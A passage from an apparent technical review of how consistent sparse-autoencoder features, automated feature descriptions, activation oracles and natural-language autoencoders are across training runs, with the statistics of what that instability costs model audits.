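Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The simplest way to match features is to pair each one with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several features may then share one neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

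Both methods give every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers also need a cutoff. They usually use a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two features. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given feature. A match above 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the two features can still differ considerably. At a cosine of 0.7, one direction accounts for 49% of the squared length of the other.

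The reported percentage of matching features also depends on the cutoff, because a stricter cutoff leaves fewer matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights can produce mostly the same pairs of features, even when far fewer of the pairs are closely aligned.

### How many features reappear

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features.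 Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier researchers had reported that seeds shared over 90% of features on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so features must differ widely in how often they reappear. Some unmatched features still had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

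Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this rate for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in a reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

reappearance rate = SAEs with a match / 95

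On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. For the remaining 38%, comparing only two runs could easily mislead.

Stable features carried most of the useful signal. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so to compare the effects of removing each kind fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more. Unstable features were more likely to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

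These results are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is active only when a user asks for help with a rare kind of attack would hardly affect them, though an auditor might be looking for that very feature.

The same team also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of control to show that some saliency maps did not depend on what the network had learned. Agreement between SAE seeds does depend on it, so it passes this test.

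### Why the headline figures differ

The 42% and 0.75 figures measure nearly the same quantity, because the average reappearance rate is also the average share of one SAE's features that have a match in another. Part of the gap probably comes from the different matching rules. Paulo and Belrose required both encoder weights and decoder directions to match, which can only lower the count, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

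The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching is an unlikely cause, because each team tried both methods and got almost the same result with either. In the GPT-2 study, the sets of features matched by the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

The SAEs also differed. Those trained on Pythia-160M had twice as many features as those trained on GPT-2, and SAEs with more features overlap less. The two sets also came from different models and from different places within them. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. But the Pythia SAEs were trained on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised their overlap. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two setups, so their separate contributions are unknown.

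The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B has the same uncertainty. Both the model and the dictionary were larger than in the Pythia experiment, so this result does not show that features of large models are inherently less reproducible.

### No unique list, or one shared space?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that there is no single list of features for it to find. An SAE's training objective has many local optima, and different starting weights lead to different ones.

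Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the unstable features, arguing that SAEs trained with different seeds often use different axes for the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Weighted sums of either set can reach every point in the region if negative weights are allowed. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so the SAEs share no features at the usual cutoff.

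To test this idea, they compared the unstable features of two SAEs and found that the main directions spanned by one set closely approximated the space spanned by the other. They also built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs trained on this data recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

The shared region in GPT-2 is large, however. The unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (about 59% to 65%). A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an unrelated vector, so knowing that a feature lies in the shared region narrows down its direction only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

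The two readings are compatible. If different seeds produce different axes for the same space, that part of the model has no unique list of features, but the space itself may still be reproducible. An auditor could then make claims about the space as a whole, but not about individual axes.

### Can better training make features consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They propose a measure called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient), which is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching M:

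PW-MCC = (1/n) max_M Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over the matched pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. Two SAEs would get this score if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, or if 75% of pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of 0.20, so the score is not the percentage of features that matched. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept those with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

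The published counts allow a rough comparison with the other studies. About 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a cutoff of 0.7. That is consistent with the 75% rate on GPT-2 for dictionaries of the same size. The data from the optimistic and pessimistic studies therefore differ less than their headline claims suggest.

Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

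Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem about when data determine a dictionary. It requires perfect reconstruction, sufficiently varied data, and a dictionary in which no two different sets of k coefficients produce the same vector. Only one dictionary then fits, apart from the order and scaling of its features. The number of examples for which the theorem guarantees this is

k · C(d, k)²

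where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For a toy SAE with d = 16 and k = 3, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800. For the GPT-2 SAEs with d = 16,384 and k = 64, it is more than 10³⁰⁰. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the toy SAEs recovered the true features with a mean cosine of about 0.97 from 50,000 examples. But the theorem guarantees nothing for SAEs trained on realistic amounts of data, and these do not reconstruct activations perfectly either.

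Another of their toy experiments helps explain the effect of dictionary size. When the data contained 80 true features and the SAE had room for 160, it recovered the true features well (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77). An SAE with spare capacity can represent the same true feature in several ways. With 800 true features and room for only 80, agreement between runs fell to 0.60.

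As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

The evidence on selection rules conflicts. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The GPT-2 experiments side with Paulo and Belrose:

| Selection rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
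|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but needed many more active features to reconstruct the activations about as well as TopK with k = 32. One possible reason for the conflict is that some ReLU SAEs contain many features that are almost never active. Such features lowered the ReLU average in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

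### Same dictionary, different active features

Even if every training run learned the same dictionary, the explanations could still differ. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE may use two at a time. It can reconstruct the vector (1.4, 1.4) as 1.4 times each of the first two, or as the sum of the last two. Both reconstructions are exact, but they share no active features.

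Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this problem can be unavoidable. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They also found that matched features from two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, almost the same as in the PW-MCC study. But the sets of features active on the same input had an average Jaccard index of only 0.40, which means the SAEs shared about 23 of the 40 features active in each.

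Their theory also gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the active features are nearly unique. The most important are that the SAE reconstructs the data well and that features active on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, point in clearly different directions. Nelson and colleagues tried three changes designed to meet such conditions:

- allowing negative coefficients, so that one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite
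- penalising similar directions among features likely to be active together
- using a more powerful encoder that refines the coefficients over five steps

On the simpler of two artificial datasets, all three changes together raised the Jaccard index from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative coefficients raised it from 0.40 to 0.63, but adding the penalty then lowered it to 0.53, and adding the new encoder lowered it further to 0.38. On the image model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the index from 0.52 to 0.59. Design changes can therefore make SAEs more consistent, but success on artificial data does not reliably predict success on a real model.

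### Pooled and archetypal SAEs

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

Part of the improvement in stability comes from choosing features for their high reappearance rates. Further training moved some features back towards lower rates, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The method also tends to discard rare features, since these are less likely to reappear.

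Fel and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2025, the archetypal SAE. It requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, with an optional small correction. The reference points are the centres of clusters that k-means finds in the model's activations. Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs were much more stable than ordinary ones.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this stability to the shared starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its features, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave ordinary SAEs the same starting directions, those SAEs were more stable than the archetypal ones. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched features, so lower values mean closer agreement.

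| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

A separate experiment on Pythia-160M gave archetypal and ordinary SAEs random starts and measured the distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour. After 50 million tokens, this distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. The tests covered one layer of Pythia-160M and images of rabbits in DINOv2, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere. But a shared starting point, like a fixed seed, makes runs agree without showing that the data favour one answer.

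Brzozowski and Chung also point out that studies vary different things between runs. The studies by Paulo and Belrose, by Song and colleagues, and by Gerasimov and colleagues changed the starting weights but kept the training data in the same order. An auditor who trains an SAE independently would probably change both, so these studies may overstate the agreement the auditor would find.

### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

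Auditors often care less about a feature's direction than about what happens when someone removes it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one feature's contribution at a chosen layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the feature's one-to-one match from another seed. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

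ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Each setting had 2,560 pairs. "Close matches" are pairs whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceeded 0.7.

| Setting | All pairs that passed | Close matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 304 of 512 (59%) |
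| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

No pair below the 0.7 cutoff passed in these settings, and almost none passed in control experiments with random directions or artificial activations. In these models, two features therefore have to match closely to have the same effect, but between 11% and 41% of close matches still failed.

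The reason is that two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li showed that the error at the layer where the feature is removed equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their coefficients agree across the image, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. Even with the most favourable r, this error is at least 1 − (cρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 cannot meet that standard at this layer, even if both features are active in exactly the same places.

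This formula correctly predicted the result at the model's output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it doesn't require running the later layers. An auditor could use it to screen many features and run the full test only on the important ones. The threshold of 0.25 was Li's choice, though, and nobody has yet shown that the pass rates are similar in language models.

### Carrying a feature graph to another seed

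Researchers also connect SAE features into graphs, where an edge shows how strongly a feature in one layer affects the score of a feature in the next. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how much of such a graph stays the same when the seed changes. The SAEs came from two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and had 16,384 features each, with k = 32.

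Li translated a graph between seeds by writing each feature from one seed as a combination of a few features from the other. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than an empty graph scores 0. Over the whole graph, the combinations scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching scored 0.22. A single counterpart was enough for only 20% of the decoder directions. This supports the idea that different seeds often give different axes for the same space.

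In practice, researchers draw only the features that are active on a given input. For that part of the graph, the translation scored 0.85 when it could use all of the other seed's features, but only 0.47 when it could use just the active ones. Much of the loss came from features that narrowly missed the TopK cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

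A tenth of the inactive features is still about 1,600, or 50 times the number of active ones. A graph that included them all would carry over better across seeds but would be much harder to read.

Li also compared two SAEs that had the same starting weights but saw the training data in a different order. Limiting the translation to active features reduced their score by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 drop between different seeds, so sharing starting weights does not solve this problem.

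### Features under altered inputs

A feature can also switch off in the same SAE when only the wording of the input changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on one text stays active on a paraphrase, using TopK SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2. Common features, active on at least half of the activation vectors, stayed active 99.8% of the time in the smallest SAE and 95.6% in the largest. For rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors, the rates were 65.0% and 58.5%, respectively.

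The larger SAEs also had a larger k, so Huang and colleagues varied the two separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the number of features made little difference. As k grows, more scores fall close to the cutoff, and a small shift is enough to change which features are active. Active features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. An auditor can therefore use a feature's score to tell whether it is likely to disappear before testing any paraphrases.

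A larger k also improved reconstruction, so someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction error alone would tend to pick one with less reliable rare features. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the SAE to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors when the input is paraphrased. This raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

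The "rare" features that Huang and colleagues tested are not especially rare by the standards of other SAEs. In the GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 features and k = 64, the average feature is active on at most 0.39% of tokens (64/16,384), which is below the range they tested. Their figures may therefore be weak evidence about the typical feature in a larger dictionary. Some losses are also legitimate, because a feature that responds to a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

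Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used new texts instead of paraphrases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, a language model read examples on which the feature was active and wrote ten similar ones. The features came from an SAE of about a million, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose written descriptions had scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those 82 were active on a fifth or fewer.

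Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs had less reliable features on average. They had to leave out features with too few examples, which excluded many of the rarest features.

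The evidence on very small changes is less direct, because Li's Pythia experiments on feature graphs altered the activations inside the model instead of the text. In 19% to 25% of cases, reducing one active feature's coefficient by 10% changed which features the next layer's TopK SAE selected. Removing the feature did so in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change in coefficients. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, such features accounted for only about 5% of the change, because ReLU coefficients rise and fall gradually from zero.

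## Written descriptions of features and their scores

An auditor examining an SAE feature mostly relies on a short description, such as "Passive voice constructions", and perhaps a score for how well the description fits. They rarely look at the feature's direction. The description and the score can both change even when the model and the SAE stay the same.

### From example texts to a score

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that researchers first automated this labelling in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, then applied it to SAE features. In the version van der Ben and colleagues tested, the language model reads the ten extracts on which a feature is most active, out of 10,000 extracts of 32 tokens each, and describes them in one or two sentences. A scoring model then judges a set of texts using only the description. There are four common ways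 to turn its judgements into a score.

Simulation is the correlation score introduced earlier, with the scoring model predicting the feature's activity on a scale from 0 to 10.

In detection, the scoring model receives ten texts that strongly activate the feature and ten random texts that don't activate it, and picks out those that fit the description. The score (AUC) is the chance that a random active text gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, this equals the average accuracy on the two groups. A scoring model that accepts eight of the ten active texts and rejects five of the ten inactive ones gets (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, while guessing would get 0.5. Fuzzing uses the same measure, but the program marks some of the tokens in a text and the scoring model judges whether the description fits them.

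Purity measures whether the feature is most active on texts that show the described concept. The scoring model rates each text as showing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the program drops the partial cases. It then ranks the remaining texts from most to least active for that feature. Suppose the first, second and fourth of four texts show the concept. The share of texts showing it is 1/1 through the first text, 2/2 through the second and 3/4 through the fourth. The purity is the average of these shares, 0.92.

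According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the widely used benchmark SAEBench reports a different score, the share of texts for which the scoring model correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

### Redrawing the examples and rewording the description

Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 SAE features at a time from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They varied four choices separately:

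- the text collection (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the draw of examples (five random sets of ten from each feature's 100 most active texts)
- the describing model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (the original description or one of three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the ICC, the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between features.

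| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Text collection | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw of examples | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Describing model | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
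| Describing model | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Simulation scores hardly depended on the wording (0.86 and 0.93), but almost none of the differences between features persisted with a new draw of examples. An estimate slightly below zero means that scores for the same feature varied at least as much as scores for different features.

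The five draws differed more than chance alone can explain, probably in some systematic way. If they were independent random samples, their averages over more than 150 features should be almost equal. But the average simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth, and on Apertus-8B the same two draws averaged 0.46 and −0.13. One possible cause is that each seed picked texts of the same ranks for every feature. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the differences between the draws' averages would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B, so the ranking of individual features would still be unreliable.

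The scores are also based on very little data. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as token-by-token prediction, but their published prompt has the scoring model return one number per text. If they computed the scores that way, each correlation is calculated from only a handful of values. A correlation of 0.5 over 20 values has a standard error of about 0.17. In detection, each of the 20 answers counts for 0.05 of the score, which is about one standard deviation between features within a draw, so one different answer can move a feature far up or down the ranking.

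Fuzzing's average scores were also barely better than guessing, between 0.51 and 0.57, so there may have been few real differences between features for the ICC to measure.

The high values for wording may be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia-160M, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

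### Steady averages, different lists

If three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 in the next, the average is 0.7 both times, but a different feature scores highest.

Detection scores on Pythia-160M showed a similar pattern. Their average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the top-ten feature lists from two draws shared only about one feature. For simulation, most pairs of lists shared none. After rewording, two top-ten lists for detection typically shared nine features. An auditor who inspects only the best-described features could therefore get an almost entirely different set after a new draw.

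A feature's score can change between draws even when its description does not, so comparing descriptions does not reveal the problem. For one Pythia-160M feature, three of the five draws produced the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The description's simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the wording was identical, the difference must have come from the test texts or from randomness in the scoring model.

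The usual measure of similarity between descriptions, which converts each one into a vector and takes the cosine, also gives high scores to descriptions that differ in meaning. One Apertus-8B feature got descriptions about titles and headings on the Pile, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. These had an average similarity of 0.81, though they would support quite different claims about the feature. The average of 0.89 between descriptions from different draws on Pythia-160M therefore doesn't show that those descriptions agree. An auditor needs to read the descriptions side by side.

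### Features that belong to one kind of text

Some of the low values for text collections may be legitimate, as when a feature for computer code scores differently on Wikipedia. Descriptions can also differ because each collection contains examples of one part of a broader concept. One Pythia-160M feature responded to bacteria in the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia and computer viruses in code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, so the feature may represent infection in general.

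This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, although the Pile's code and academic papers could account for some difference. Van der Ben and colleagues report that the ten best features on these two collections overlapped 0.68 times as much as chance would predict. But their results table gives 0.68 as the average over all pairs of collections for Pythia-160M, so the figure may not be specific to the Pile and C4. Drawing new examples from the Pile alone lowered the ICC for simulation at least as much as changing the collection did, which is better evidence of noise.

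### Comparing SAEs and repeating the scores

Researchers often use these scores to decide which type of SAE is easiest to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variation in scores among the four choices and the type of SAE. The type accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of eight cases and 15% in the other. A difference between two published averages may therefore come from the text collection or the draw.

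They did not vary the scoring model. In *C²R* (2026), replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave scores that correlated with the originals at more than 0.81 for every method tested. This is some reassurance, but both models come from OpenAI, and a correlation would not show whether one gives higher scores overall.

Averaging over several draws should make the scores more reliable. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over m draws is

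m · ICC / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC)

Detection on Pythia-160M has an ICC of 0.18, so it takes 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75. Each draw needs about five calls to a language model, one for the description and four for the scores, so 14 draws take about 70 calls per feature. At the speed of the original experiment, that would take about four minutes for one feature and 48 days for all 16,384 in the dictionary. Repetition is therefore practical for the few features an audit relies on. An auditor who wants to judge one particular description should keep it fixed and redraw only the test texts, because otherwise each draw would test a different description.

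### Models that put activations into words

Newer methods don't use a dictionary of features. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such models on about a million examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a free-form description of an activation, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

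Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, come closest to measuring how repeatable oracles are. They used models that they or other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without naming it. Four oracles had to find the word from the models' activations, answering each of 6,000 questions 20 times. Torrielli and colleagues reduced each answer to one word and counted how often the most common word appeared.

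For the Qwen3-8B oracle at a sampling temperature of 1, the most common word was right 40.2% of the time. The calibration error, the average gap between agreement and accuracy, was 5.7 percentage points, so average agreement must have been between about 35% and 46%. The same reasoning gives an average agreement of at most 56% for any of the four oracles. A single answer is therefore a poor predictor of the oracle's next answer.

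Correct answers still had more agreement than wrong ones in 72% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the oracle. Asking the oracle for its confidence did not help identify correct answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 almost every time, although it was right in only 22% of cases.

Rewording the question can also change an oracle's score. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle had to identify the answer that a model was about to give. Given the same activations, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases when the question was open, 7 when it asked what the model was recommending, and 11 when it offered the choice of "walk or drive". The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing between two options would get at least 11 right about 10% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,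 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings shifted oracles' scores by 10% in either direction in tests at Anthropic.

No published figure appears to exist for how often two NLA descriptions of the same activation agree, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample descriptions at random. They found that claims which recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. This is a useful check, but neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so mistakes can recur too.

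Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained each version of their NLA from three seeds. In one test, which resembles a real audit, a model invents a fact because a tool is broken, and a judge checks whether the NLA's descriptions reveal that the model represents the fact as made up. Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions because it had "very large seed noise". After the first 100 steps of training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period, even as the reconstruction of activations kept improving, so longer training was not a reliable way to improve weak descriptions.

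An NLA can reconstruct activations well and still describe the text falsely. An NLA normally starts by learning from another model's guesses about what a text brings to mind. For a stress test in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained one NLA on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones, then gave both the same further training. The two captured 70% and 68% of the variance in the activations, but only 7.6% and 0.7% of their claims about the text were true. Both used a small model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, and 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true.

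A description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the right activation was identified from its description, among 1,000 candidates, 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

An auditor can avoid retraining the NLA after every small update to a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. Using the same NLA before and after an update also prevents differences between NLA training runs from affecting the comparison.

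## What unstable explanations cost an audit

How much an unstable explanation harms an audit depends first on what the auditor is examining. Suppose a lender uses one fixed model and a refused applicant asks why. If a retrained copy would have relied on a different feature, that alone does no harm, because the copy did not make the decision. Only variation in the analysis of the fixed model matters, such as SHAP scores that change with the background rows, or an SAE feature that appears under one seed but not another.

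Differences between retrained models matter if the audit covers a training process or a product that the developer regularly retrains. In the lending simulation by Caraker and colleagues, retraining often changed the main reason for a refusal, so an auditor who examines one version of a model can't assume that the next will rely on the same features.

To make a claim about a training process, an auditor has to examine several models. If ten independently trained copies are all free of a fault, the fault could still arise in up to 26% of training runs (at 95% confidence), because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor would need 59 copies without the fault to bring that limit below 5%. An auditor who only wants to know whether an update changed the model needs fewer copies, but has to know how much the explanation of the old model varies from run to run without an update.

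When the variation matters, an auditor may miss a fault, raise a false alarm or contradict another auditor. A person may get a different reason for the same decision on another day, and a developer can report only the analysis that suits it. Repeating the analysis reduces some of these risks but takes time and computing power.

### Missed faults

Suppose a fault is visible only through one SAE feature, which reappears in a share p of independently trained SAEs. The chance that n SAEs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding it at least once requires

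n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05, the rate at or below which Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable, this gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 SAEs. For p = 0.75, the average rate in their main GPT-2 experiment, three are enough. An auditor who trusts a feature only if it appears in two SAEs needs more:

| Reappearance rate | SAEs needed to find it once | SAEs needed to find it twice |
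|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 75% | 3 | 5 |

Three SAEs would still miss many features, because 0.75 is an average over features with very different rates. About 10% of the GPT-2 features were unstable, and three SAEs would miss each of those at least 85% of the time. They would therefore miss at least 8% of all features. The auditor also has to notice the right feature among the 16,384 in each dictionary.

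The calculation is too pessimistic if a fault affects several features. If ten features are relevant and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing, a single SAE has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

An auditor who doesn't know what fault to look for can also miss it because the explanation doesn't reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on cues that had nothing to do with the task. In one case, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from children below puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with the cue.

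They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who did not know which misleading cues to look for, those who saw SmoothGrad heat maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4. Those who saw only the predictions gave both a 4. The heat maps may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. Even participants who knew about the cues gave it a 3 with SmoothGrad. Its median rating fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies.

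Run-to-run variation makes such faults harder to recognise. On ordinary X-rays without the tag, gradient maps from the normal and faulty networks had a structural similarity of only 0.37. But an auditor can't attribute that difference to the fault without knowing how similar the maps from two normal networks trained with different seeds would be. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

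### False alarms

The same experiments produced misleading evidence against normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On dog photographs, plain gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. Large blank areas in the maps may account for part of this similarity, but an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the wrong network relied on it.

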